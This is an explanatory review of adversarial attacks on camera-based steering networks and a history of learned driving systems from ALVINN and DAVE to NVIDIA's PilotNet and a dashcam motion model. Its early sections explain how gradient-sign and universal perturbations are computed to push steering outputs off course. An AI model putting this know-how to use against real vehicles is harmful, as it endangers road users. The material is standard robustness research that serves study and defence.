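# Universal adversarial perturbations against learned driving and obstacle-avoidance systems

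## What a universal perturbation is and what it acts on

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed, small pattern of pixel changes that pushes a neural network towards a wrong output on most of the images that contain it. In a car that steers by camera, the pattern stays the same from frame to frame while the view of the road changes. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, computed such a pattern for 66 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car stops at a red light in wet weather. No pixel value changed by more than 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a limit the team chose so that a person would not notice the difference. With the pattern on every frame, the steering output of CILRS, the driving network under test, moved to the right by 41.9° on average, and its speed output rose by the equivalent of 26.3 km/h. No car ran the light. The team fed stored images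 to the network and compared its outputs with and without the pattern. (The work is older than its date suggests: a journal published *UniAda* (2024) two years earlier.)

CILRS is an end-to-end driving model, a network trained as a whole to map sensor input to driving commands. It takes a camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation instruction, and returns one value for steering and one for acceleration. Its developers used imitation learning, training it to reproduce what an expert driver did in ten hours of recorded simulated driving. Other end-to-end models return a planned path instead of a steering value.

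The alternative is a modular system, in which a perception component finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, a planning component chooses a path, and a control component turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can inspect what passes between the components, and an error in perception does harm only if it survives the later stages. An end-to-end model has no such separate stages. It is one differentiable function, so anyone who has its parameters can calculate how a change in any pixel would change the steering. Driving systems have been moving from modular towards end-to-end designs, according to *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end models and ways to detect them.

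### Steering as a regression problem

Most research on adversarial attacks concerns classifiers, which choose a label from a list. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. Steering networks and networks that estimate a drone's distance to collision solve regression problems, which means they output a number on a continuous scale. Almost any change to the input moves that number a little, so researchers have to decide how large a change counts as a successful attack. In one frame that Zhang and colleagues show, the predicted steering angle goes from 0.1° to 21°, which is clearly harmful, but a move from 0.1° to 0.4° would not matter on the road.

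Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, called this line the adversarial threshold and set it at 0.3 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. Their three networks had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.09 to 0.11 on ordinary test images, so an attack had to move the output by about three times that error to count as a success. They chose 0.3 partly because a path with that deviation, drawn on a road image, clearly turned the wrong way. The threshold is still a choice, and success rates from two papers are comparable only if their thresholds match. Zhang and colleagues reported results at four thresholds, and for CILRS the share of frames on which their attack succeeded fell from 96.3% at 3.5° to 45.4% at 28°.

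Two measures recur in this literature. For a recording of $N$ frames, with $f(x_n)$ the model's output on frame $x_n$ and $\tau$ the perturbation, the mean error is

$$\mathrm{ME} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d\,\big(f(x_n+\tau)-f(x_n)\big)$$

and the success rate is

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,d\,\big(f(x_n+\tau)-f(x_n)\big) > \delta\,\big].$$

Here $d$ is +1 if the attacker wants a larger output (usually a right turn, by convention) and −1 if the attacker wants a smaller one. The bracket is 1 for a frame whose output moves in the intended direction by more than the threshold $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. A pattern that turns the wheel sharply in the wrong direction therefore lowers the mean error.

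The two measures can give different impressions of the same attack. Against MotionTransformer, a network that also receives a map of the motion between frames, Zhang and colleagues report a mean steering error of 3.54° over seven real-world clips. The steering output changed by more than 3.5° in only a third of the frames, so a minority of badly affected frames raised the average. Both measures also compare the attacked output with the model's own output on the clean frame, not with what a competent driver would have done. A high score therefore shows that the pattern controls the output, but not how dangerous the new command is.

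### Adversarial examples and the gradient-sign formula

Universal perturbations grew out of an earlier finding about single images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label to an image $x$, while keeping the pixel values of $x+r$ valid. For every network and every sample image they studied, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the changed images adversarial examples. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input to which a small, crafted change is made, causing a wrong output.

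The search by Szegedy and colleagues was slow, because it solved an optimisation problem for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the input image, $y$ is the correct answer for it, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, which training has fixed. The loss $J$ measures how wrong the network's output is. Its gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J$, contains one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero). The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The attacker adds the resulting perturbation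 $\eta$ to $x$, which moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

A simple linear model shows why such small steps add up. If the output is a sum of the pixel values weighted by $w$, adding $\eta$ changes it by $w^\top\eta$, and choosing $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes every term positive. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the total change is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the size of the image although no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. If each weight had magnitude 0.01 and pixel values ran from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2/255 would shift the output by about 3.9. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by only about 0.017, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real networks are not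 linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the calculation to work. Their best-known demonstration changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

The formula needs a small change for steering. An attacker who wants the wheel to turn right can replace $J$ with the steering output, and the gradient then gives the direction in which increasing each pixel's value turns the wheel. Deng and colleagues similarly adapted an optimisation-based attack by replacing the wrong label it would target in a classifier with the original prediction plus a fixed offset. They left out two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, because both depend on features that only classifiers have, such as a boundary between labels.

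All these perturbations are image-specific because the gradient depends on $x$, so the attacker must compute a new one for each frame while the car is moving. Deng and colleagues found that their optimisation-based attack added between 0.10 and 0.24 seconds to each prediction, depending on the network. The universal version, whose pattern is computed in advance, added less than 0.0001 seconds.

### Universal over which images?

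Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the original definition, for classifiers. A perturbation is universal if it stays within a size limit and changes the label of an image, drawn at random from a stated distribution, with at least a stated probability. For regression, Zhang and colleagues replace the changed label with the threshold. A perturbation $\tau$ is then universal for a model $f$ over a set of images $X$ if

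$$|f(x+\tau)-f(x)| > \delta \ \text{ for most } x \in X, \quad \text{with } \|\tau\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The expression $\|\tau\|_p$ measures the size of the perturbation. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any pixel value, the measure behind the limit of 2 in the red-light case; with $p=2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole pattern, which permits larger changes in a few places if the rest stay small. (In the paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues $\delta$ has another meaning, the share of images allowed to escape, which invites confusion when one reads the two side by side.)

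The meaning of "universal" therefore depends on $X$. For Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, $X$ is natural photographs in general. They computed each pattern on 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others not used in the computation. For Zhang and colleagues, $X$ is one driving record. Their fourteen clips run from 15 to 66 frames, and they scored each pattern on the same frames they had used to compute it. Consecutive frames of one street look much alike, so working on all of them is a far easier test than working on unseen photographs of varied subjects. The 41.9° in the red-light case comes from 66 images and does not show what the same pattern would do at the next junction. Any claim of universality in driving raises the same question. Surveys are not much help here because their definitions differ. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad,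 2020) defines a universal perturbation as a single one effective on all inputs in the training dataset, while *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) defines it as one that fools a given model on any image with high probability.

### What the attacker knows, and where the pattern sits

Akhtar and Mian also stress that "universal" means across images, not across models. When a perturbation succeeds on a model other than the one it was computed for, this is called transfer. Transfer matters because attackers differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore calculate gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and can at most send the model inputs and observe the outputs, or train a substitute model and hope that a perturbation made for the substitute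 transfers.

Perturbations computed on one steering network have often failed on another. Four of the five attacks that Deng and colleagues tried succeeded on about 98% of images on average when the attacker had full knowledge of the network, but the average fell to 4% when they reused the perturbations on a different network. Zhang and colleagues also found weak transfer from CILRS to CILR, even though CILRS is an extension of CILR and both learned from the same simulated driving data. The red-light result comes from a white-box attack, so it is best read as the upper range of what an attacker could do, not as what an attacker without knowledge of the system could do.

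A perturbation that covers the whole frame exists only as data, so an attacker must alter the image after the camera has taken it. Deng and colleagues assume malicious software inside the vehicle, and *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) assumes an attacker who already controls some of the car's electronic control units. These are strong assumptions, and an attacker with that access might have simpler ways to do harm, although Deng and colleagues reply that cruder tampering would be easier to notice.

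An adversarial patch does not need such access. Its designer computes a visible pattern, confined to one region of the scene, that has to keep working as the car approaches and the distance, angle and light change. *DeepBillboard* (2020) argues that digital pixel changes may never occur in the physical world and uses billboards instead. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) places shapes on the track itself. Some authors call patches universal too, because one pattern acts on a whole sequence of frames.

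### Recorded frames and moving cars

The red-light experiment was an open-loop (or offline) test. The images were fixed in advance, so the network's prediction on frame 30 could not affect frame 31. In a closed-loop (or online) test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each command changes the next image. Open-loop error can therefore understate or overstate the effect on driving. A steady bias of a few degrees may carry the car out of its lane within seconds as small errors compound. But the model may also correct itself once the images show the car drifting, in which case even a sizable open-loop error has little effect on the car's path. A large error on isolated frames may also do little harm, because a heavy vehicle does not respond instantly to one bad command.

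Open-loop numbers are nonetheless more common because they are easier to produce. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) reported that the vast majority of demonstrations examined perception in isolation from control. Seven years later, *AD$^2$* still describes closed-loop work on the robustness of end-to-end driving as very limited.

### Inputs that someone searched for and inputs that a car merely meets

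Driving models also fail without an attacker, when a car meets snow, glare or a road layout that the training data did not cover. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, and the difference between the training data and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues distinguish adversarial inputs from these by intention, because an attacker designs an adversarial input against a particular model, while an out-of-distribution input that the model gets wrong occurs by chance.

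Adversarial images differ from unfamiliar ones because they come from a search for inputs that make the network fail. Whether adversarial images lie within the training distribution is disputed. Zhang and colleagues say that their perturbed images conform to it, while Goodfellow and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, that adversarial examples expose a network at points that have low probability under the data. The answer depends on whether one judges by appearance or by exact pixel values, but it doesn't affect the definition of an attack.

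In an experiment on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues showed how much searching for a perturbation matters. Changes computed for one small network, with an average size of 0.058 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1), made it misread every training image. Random noise of strength 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. A test fleet could therefore drive a very long way through ordinary sensor noise without meeting an adversarial perturbation, and its clean record would be weak evidence of how the model behaves under attack. Fog is harder to classify, because a car may run into it by chance, but a tester can also search for the particular fog that turns the wheel furthest. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) defines an adversarial loss for steering prediction and counts changes of weather among the circumstances that can mislead a model.

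## Learning to avoid obstacles from camera images, 1989 to 2005

Researchers were training networks to steer from camera images more than two decades before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) presented a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van along a wooded path at Carnegie Mellon University. The network was an early end-to-end driving model, with no separate program for finding the road.

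### ALVINN

The network's main input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau used only the blue channel, which gave the strongest contrast between the road and its surroundings. A laser range finder supplied another 8 by 32 values, and one last input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. The network was fully connected (every unit in one layer was linked to every unit in the next) and had about 36,600 weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

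Forty-five of the outputs stood for directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the direction with the highest output. The training target was a set of nine values that peaked at 1.00 for the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead and tapered to 0.10 on either side. Pomerleau generated 1,200 artificial road scenes for training because photographing enough different roads would have been difficult. After 40 passes through them, the network chose a direction within two steps of the correct one on about 90% of new simulated images.

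On the real 400-metre path, the van drove accurately at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. A conventional program at the same university drove about as well at twice the speed, on a faster computer. The program's developers needed many months to reach that level, while ALVINN trained in half an hour once the road generator existed.

In this first version, the correct answers came from the geometry of the artificial roads. Pomerleau first used imitation learning with a smaller network, described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. It had 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, and it trained in about five minutes while a person drove the van. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so a recording of good driving has no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore used software to shift and rotate each image into 14 more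 views, as if the van had been elsewhere on the road, and adjusted the steering direction for each. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for as much as half a mile at a time.

One of these networks drove well in one direction along a dirt road but swerved from side to side on the way back. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that the network had relied mainly on a ditch along the right-hand side, because the road hardly differed from the ground around it. On the return trip the ditch was on the left. He concluded that these networks tend to rely on any image feature that consistently accompanies the correct steering. Nobody had tampered with the images, but the case shows that a network can depend on features that no engineer would have chosen.

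Pomerleau also trained an ALVINN network to avoid obstacles using laser range images. A later project, DAVE, aimed to do the same with cameras alone.

### Why DAVE's designers gave up range maps

DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle) was a small robot truck funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005), LeCun, Muller and colleagues wanted it to drive across unfamiliar ground using cameras instead of laser or radar. Cameras are cheaper and smaller, use less power, and do not emit a signal that reveals the vehicle's position.

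The established way to steer by cameras was to build a range map. A stereo program matches points between the images from two cameras, calculates each point's distance from the shift between them, and marks the obstacles. Choosing a steering angle from a good range map is easy, but outdoors the map is often poor because tall grass, bushes, water, repeating textures and changing light make points hard to match. Stereo also has a short range, which limits how fast a robot can safely drive.

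LeCun and colleagues argued that the robot needs a steering angle, and that the range map was only a way to get one. They trained a single network to compute the steering angle directly from the pair of images. This removed the need to calibrate the cameras or design feature detectors by hand, and it let the network use visual cues other than depth.

### The truck and its network

The robot was a modified radio-controlled truck, 50 cm long, that typically drove at about 2 metres per second. Two cameras, each with a field of view of about 100 degrees, sat 110 mm apart behind a clear plastic window. The truck was too small to carry a capable computer, so it sent its video by analogue radio to a PC, which sent back steering and throttle commands. The network took about 60 milliseconds to process each pair of images. Including all other processing, the system updated its steering ten times a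 second, or once every 20 cm at typical speed.

DAVE used a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and so looks for the same local feature everywhere. Each filter uses the same weights at every position. The network could therefore have 3.15 million connections but only about 72,000 trainable parameters. It had six layers:

| Layer | Output | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 6 planes of 149 × 58 | Brightness and two colour components from each camera |
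| 1 | 6 maps of 147 × 56 | Filters of 3 × 3: one map from the left camera, one from the right, four from both |
| 2 | 6 maps of 49 × 14 | Averages over blocks of 3 × 4 |
| 3 | 24 maps of 45 × 12 | Filters of 5 × 3 |
| 4 | 24 maps of 9 × 4 | Averages over blocks of 5 × 3 |
| 5 | 100 single values | Filters of 9 × 4, each covering a whole map |
| 6 | 2 values | Left and right steering |

The four first-layer maps that drew on both cameras could compare the position of a feature in the two images, which is the raw material of depth perception. A large value on the first output meant a left turn and a large value on the second a right turn. (The published figures do not quite add up. LeCun and colleagues give 2,400 filters for the fifth layer, which would hold 86,400 weights by themselves. The project's final report, Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End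 Learning* (2004), lists 1,920, which fits its total of 71,886 parameters.)

### The recordings and the error rate

To collect training data, a person drove the truck by joystick while wearing video goggles that showed the view from one camera. The driver went straight ahead until an obstacle was close, then steered around it, always turning at about the same distance from it. According to LeCun and colleagues, the team recorded on 17 days in the winter of 2003 to 2004, in parks, playgrounds, front and back yards and cluttered construction sites. The final report instead gives 17 days for an earlier, larger collection. The team recorded about 127,000 pairs of frames in 1,500 clips. They used 95,000 pairs for training and kept 32,000 for testing, from different clips and often from different places.

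The team sorted every steering angle into left, straight or right and counted how often the network's category differed from the driver's. The error rate was 25.1% on the training frames and 35.8% on the test frames.

LeCun and colleagues gave several reasons why this did not mean that the truck would hit a third of the obstacles. If the truck can pass a tree on either side, the network may go left where the driver went right, which counts as an error even though it is safe. The network may also begin the same turn slightly earlier or later than the driver. Two steering angles can fall on opposite sides of a category boundary even though either would take the truck safely past the obstacle. The boundaries were also somewhat arbitrary, so the team considered the percentages useful only for comparing networks.

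These are good reasons to distrust the error rate, but the alternative evidence was weak. The team graphed the network's steering against the driver's for 8,000 test frames and judged from the graph that the truck would have missed very few obstacles. This was still an open-loop comparison, judged by eye. LeCun and colleagues called actual runs the best measure, but they referred readers to videos of them and gave no count of collisions. They also did not report the error rate of a network that always chose "straight", which would have provided a baseline for the 35.8%.

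The percentages were useful for comparing networks, and the most informative comparison in the final report concerned depth. Net-Scale Technologies trained a copy of the network with one camera's picture fed to both inputs, which removed all stereo information. This copy agreed with the driver on 62.8% of test frames, compared with 64.2% for the two-camera network at the same stage of training. The two behaved alike in most indoor trials, although the team could arrange situations in which only the two-camera network avoided the obstacle. DAVE had therefore learned to use depth when necessary, but the appearance of the scene was enough for most frames.

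### Why DAVE worked from single frames

DAVE had no memory and chose each steering command from one pair of images taken at the same moment. LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that several successive frames would make nearby obstacles easier to detect, because near objects shift more than distant ones as the robot moves. The project originally planned to use two successive frames, but the team rejected the idea because of what a network would learn from them.

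People steer smoothly. Over a tenth of a second the steering angle hardly changes, so the present rate of turn is an excellent prediction of what the driver will do next, and anyone can read the rate of turn from two successive frames. Suppose $r_t$ is the rate of turn visible at frame $t$, expressed as a steering angle. A network that ignores the obstacles and outputs $\hat{s}_t = r_t$ will match the driver on almost every recorded frame. But once the network is driving, the rate of turn is the result of its own last command, so that $r_t = \hat{s}_{t-1}$ and

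$$\hat{s}_t = r_t = \hat{s}_{t-1} = \dots = \hat{s}_0.$$

The robot would keep whatever turn it started with, and LeCun and colleagues predicted that it would drive in circles. By the same logic, a robot that started out straight would hit the first tree in its path. A better score on recordings might therefore mean that the network was relying less on its view of the terrain. Pomerleau had guarded against a similar shortcut in ALVINN. The relative brightness of road and surroundings rarely changes between frames, so early in training he gave the brightness input random values to stop the network from copying it to the brightness output. Researchers later studied the problem in road driving under the name causal confusion.

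For DAVE, this was a prediction rather than a trial result. But the project had a related problem when Net-Scale Technologies tried to improve the robot by letting it drive itself. A person supervised and took over only when the robot was clearly heading for an obstacle. The network trained on recordings of these drives went straight ahead and almost never tried to avoid anything. The team thought this happened because most of the new recordings taught it to drive straight and very few examples showed a correction. A second attempt put almost all the weight on the moments when the person had taken over. The resulting network did better, but still not as well as the one trained on ordinary human driving.

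### The claim of robustness

LeCun and colleagues said DAVE's main advantage was its robustness to the extreme diversity of off-road situations. The test clips partly support this claim. Many came from places absent from the training data, and the published examples include a scene with strong backlighting and a large difference in brightness between the two cameras. But all the recordings were made in a single season, with the sun low in the sky, and in the kinds of places where one small team could drive a model truck.

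Radio noise is the part of the claim closest to adversarial perturbations. Interference and dropouts had damaged about 5% of the frames, and the team left these frames in both the training and the test data. LeCun and colleagues say they wanted realistic conditions, and according to the final report, cutting the frames out by hand would also have taken too long. The truck could evidently drive despite such noise, and New York University, where LeCun worked, lists a video of a test run in which it copes with very noisy images.

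The test score is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because LeCun and colleagues did not report the error on damaged frames separately. If the network had got every one of them wrong, they would have contributed at most 5 points to the 35.8% error. The network's lack of memory also made occasional noise less dangerous, since a single corrupted frame could affect only one command, which lasted a tenth of a second. Longer-lasting faults in the data may have done more harm. With earlier recordings, made with less reliable video equipment and a less practised driver, the same network had agreed with the driver on only 42.3% of test frames. However, the team had changed several things at once, and the test frames had probably changed too, so the improvement does not show how much noise mattered.

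None of this shows how DAVE would have responded to a computed perturbation. Radio interference is unrelated to the network's weights, so its effects tend to cancel out, as random noise did in the earlier linear example. The effects of a universal perturbation would not cancel out, and a network without memory could not use an earlier clean image instead. DAVE's input had 51,852 values, about as many as the image in that example, but it is unknown whether its network would have behaved like the linear model. Its designers computed no perturbation against it, and adversarial examples were not discovered until 2013.

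### LAGR and the later verdict on DAVE

DAVE was a pilot study for a larger DARPA programme, Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), which began in December 2004. According to New York University, the robot's success contributed to the decision to launch LAGR.

LAGR tested its robots far more strictly than DAVE did. Jackel, Hackett and colleagues (2007) describe the tests in *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation*. DARPA gave eight teams identical 100 kg robots and a modular baseline program for stereo analysis, obstacle detection and path planning. Every month the teams sent in their code, and DARPA's testers ran it on a course of about 100 metres that the teams had not seen. To account for differences in difficulty between courses, the testers divided each robot's speed by the baseline program's speed on the same course. By the end of the first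 phase, all eight teams' robots drove 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast as the baseline.

The group behind DAVE took part with a different system. In *Online Learning for Offroad Robots*, Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues wrote that ALVINN and DAVE needed large amounts of human-labelled data and kept no map of their surroundings. Their LAGR robot used stereo range maps, which DAVE's designers had abandoned, to label the ground within about 12 metres as passable or blocked. It trained a classifier on those labels as it drove, applied the classifier to ground as far as 35 metres away, and planned a route on a map. Measured against the stereo labels, the classifier's error was 15% with this learning switched on and 32% with it off. A later version, which Hadsell, Ben and colleagues (2009) described in *Learning long-range vision for autonomous off-road driving*, recognised obstacles and paths more than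 100 metres away.

LAGR ended with a test in San Antonio, where the organisers placed the goal directly behind a dead end. Scientific American's *No Directions Required* reported that many teams' robots lacked the long-range vision to avoid the dead end on the first run. LeCun said the best systems had been 2.5 times as fast as the baseline, and that it was hard to tell whether people would regard the programme as a success or a failure.

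Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wrote in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that DAVE had not been reliable enough to replace more modular approaches to off-road driving. It had averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex environments. They were in a good position to know, since they included Muller and Beat Flepp, who had built DAVE, and Lawrence Jackel, who had created LAGR at DARPA. However, they were also introducing a successor for public roads, DAVE-2, and did not say how many runs the average was based on.

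At 2 metres per second, the truck took ten seconds and about 100 steering commands to cover the 20 metres between crashes. It therefore crashed much less often than it disagreed with a human driver, as LeCun and colleagues had argued. Their impression that it would miss very few obstacles may also have been fair, because a small truck can pass many obstacles in 20 metres of a cluttered back yard.

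## Learning to drive on roads from large datasets, 2016 to 2019

Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, two of DAVE's builders, joined NVIDIA in February 2015 to find out whether the same approach would work for a full-sized car on public roads. About a year later their network, DAVE-2, was steering a Lincoln sedan around New Jersey. NVIDIA soon renamed it PilotNet, and the original version became the standard target for researchers who attack steering networks.

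### DAVE-2 and its side cameras

DAVE-2 steers from a single camera behind the windscreen. Bojarski and colleagues gave it nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, roughly three and a half times as many as DAVE had. The first layer rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. Five convolutional layers follow. The first three use 5 × 5 filters that move two pixels at a time, and the last two use 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to one number.

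That number is $1/r$, where $r$ is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. It is zero on a straight road, negative for left turns and positive for right turns, so a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres corresponds to 0.02. The team chose this measure because it does not depend on the geometry of a particular car. DAVE-2 did not control speed, which the team left to the Lincoln's adaptive cruise control.

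By late March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. They kept only stretches where the driver stayed in one lane, and included extra frames from curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. Training minimised the mean squared difference between the network's output and the correct command.

A recording of good driving has no examples of the car recovering from an error, as Pomerleau had found with ALVINN. NVIDIA's recording car therefore carried three cameras. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the centre camera would have recorded if the car had been further to that side. Software simulated other shifts, and all rotations, by warping the picture from the nearest camera. For each altered picture, the team replaced the driver's command with one that would bring the car back to the right position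 and heading within two seconds.

The rotations mattered as much as the shifts. An early network trained only on shifted pictures drove a small robot along a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off it. Adding rotated pictures solved the problem, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

To warp a picture correctly, the software would have needed the distance to every point in it. Without those distances, the team assumed that everything below the horizon lay on flat ground and everything above it was infinitely far away, which distorts poles, trees and other cars. In 2016 they thought these distortions did little harm to training, but three years later they traced a serious fault to the distortions.

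### What 98% autonomy meant

Before taking a network onto the road, the team tested it in a simulator made from recorded video. The simulator warped each frame to show the view from wherever the network's earlier commands had taken the virtual car, so this was a closed-loop test that used real pictures. Whenever the car strayed more than one metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, and defined

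$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{number of interventions} \times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in s}}\right) \times 100.$$

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give an autonomy of 90%.

On real roads, they measured the share of time the car steered itself. The figure was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each intervention took six seconds, that is one intervention every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without any intervention. But in 2020 Bojarski and colleagues reported that the early system averaged only about 10 km between interventions on that highway, or about six minutes at 100 km/h.

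By mid-2020 the average distance on highways had risen to about 500 km, not counting places where highways split or merge. By then PilotNet had a deeper network and produced a planned path instead of a steering value, because the same steering angle produces different paths depending on the car and the road surface.

### Which parts of the image controlled the steering

Engineers cannot tell from a network's weights why it steers as it does, so the NVIDIA group looked for the image regions that most influenced the steering. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) combined the activity of all the convolutional layers into a map of the regions where the network responded most strongly. The map highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of parked cars, and the grass beside unmarked roads.

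They then checked whether these regions controlled the output. In 200 images, they moved the highlighted regions and a 30-pixel margin around them sideways, leaving the rest of the picture in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole picture, while moving only the background had a much smaller effect. They concluded that PilotNet relied on features that make sense to a person. The experiment supports this for ordinary road scenes, but it tested only the movement of large visible regions. A network that responds to lane markings can also respond to faint patterns, which this experiment did not test.

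The group found such a response by accident in 2019. Simulator scores kept rising, but driving on real roads became less stable. The first clue came from networks trained only to stay in their lane. They changed lanes perfectly when recordings of lane changes were included in the simulator tests by mistake. The team worked out that warping leaves traces in a picture that show how far the virtual car has moved from the human driver's path. A network could score well by steering back towards that path, whatever the road looked like.

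To measure the effect, the team recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right edge. A network that follows the road should behave the same way on both recordings. One that follows the traces should drift towards the driver's side each time. Let $y_L$ and $y_R$ be the network's average distance from the lane centre on the left and right recordings, $\bar{y}$ the mean of the two, and $y_{HL}$ and $y_{HR}$ the driver's distances. The score is

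$$\frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L-\bar{y}}{y_{HL}}+\frac{y_R-\bar{y}}{y_{HR}}\right| \times 100\%.$$

The score is 0% for a network that ignores the traces and 100% for one that copies the driver's position exactly. Networks trained to reproduce the human driver's path often scored above 50%. When the team trained them on lane centres that people had marked by hand, the scores fell below 5% and the cars drove well on the road.

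The networks used the traces even in synthetic images of flat ground, where no upright object could be distorted. The team concluded that networks can pick up pixel-level effects that people cannot see. Nobody had designed these traces to affect the steering. They are only partly comparable to an adversarial attack, because the networks had learned from thousands of pictures in which the traces went together with the correct answer, and an attacker does not have that help from the training data.

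### Predicting motion from dashcam video

NVIDIA trained DAVE-2 on data from cars it had equipped itself. Ordinary dashboard cameras could supply far more video, but they do not record the steering wheel's angle, and the same angle has different effects in different cars. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-end Learning of Driving Models from Large-scale Video Datasets*, avoided both problems by predicting egomotion, the vehicle's own movement, instead of the controls of a particular car. Their model $F(s,a)$ estimates how likely action $a$ is in state $s$, which includes the video so far and, in some versions, the car's earlier speed. In the main experiment, the model chose among four actions for the next third of a second: go straight, stop (or slow down), turn left and turn right.

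Because the model outputs probabilities, it can represent several distinct options at once. In another experiment, it gave a probability to each of 180 ranges of turning rate. In one scene, as a car began to turn left at an intersection, the model gave most of the probability to continuing the turn and a little to going straight. It gave almost none to the directions in between, which led into a wall. A network like DAVE-2, which outputs one number and is trained to minimise squared error, would tend towards the average of the two options.

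The team also released the Berkeley DeepDrive Video dataset (BDDV), with more than 10,000 hours of dashcam video from cities, highways and rural areas. Smartphone sensors, including GPS and gyroscopes, recorded how each car moved. The largest earlier public dataset they compared it with had 214 hours. The experiments used only a small part of BDDV, with 21,808 clips for training, 1,470 for validation and 3,561 for testing. After the team cut each clip to 36 seconds, the training set totaled about 218 hours, roughly 2% of BDDV. They kept three frames per second to avoid near-duplicates.

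Their network, FCN-LSTM, has two parts. The first is a fully convolutional network (FCN), which turns each frame into a grid of features. Xu and colleagues adapted it from AlexNet, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet photographs. They removed two of its pooling layers, which shrink the grid, and spread out the sampling points of the later filters, so that the network could cover a wide area and still preserve the positions of things in the frame. The second part is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with 64 units that combines the current frame's features with information carried over from earlier frames. DAVE's designers had chosen not to give their network successive frames because they feared it would simply continue the current turn.

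### Driving perplexity and the speed-only result

Xu and colleagues borrowed their measure, perplexity, from language modelling, where it shows how well a model predicts the next word. For a recording with states $s_1,\dots,s_t$ in which the driver took actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \Big(F(s_1,a_1)\times F(s_2,a_2)\times\dots\times F(s_t,a_t)\Big)^{-1/t},$$

which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the driver's actions.

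A model that always gave the driver's actual action a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, while one that gave each of the four actions a probability of ¼ would have a perplexity of 4. The published results are the logarithms of perplexity, so a perfect score is 0 and a uniform guess scores about 1.39. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's most likely action was the one the driver took.

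| Model | Log perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess, weighted by how common each action is | 0.989 | 42.1% |
| Previous speed only, with LSTM | 0.555 | 80.1% |
| One frame | 0.491 | 82.0% |
| Three frames | 0.445 | 83.2% |
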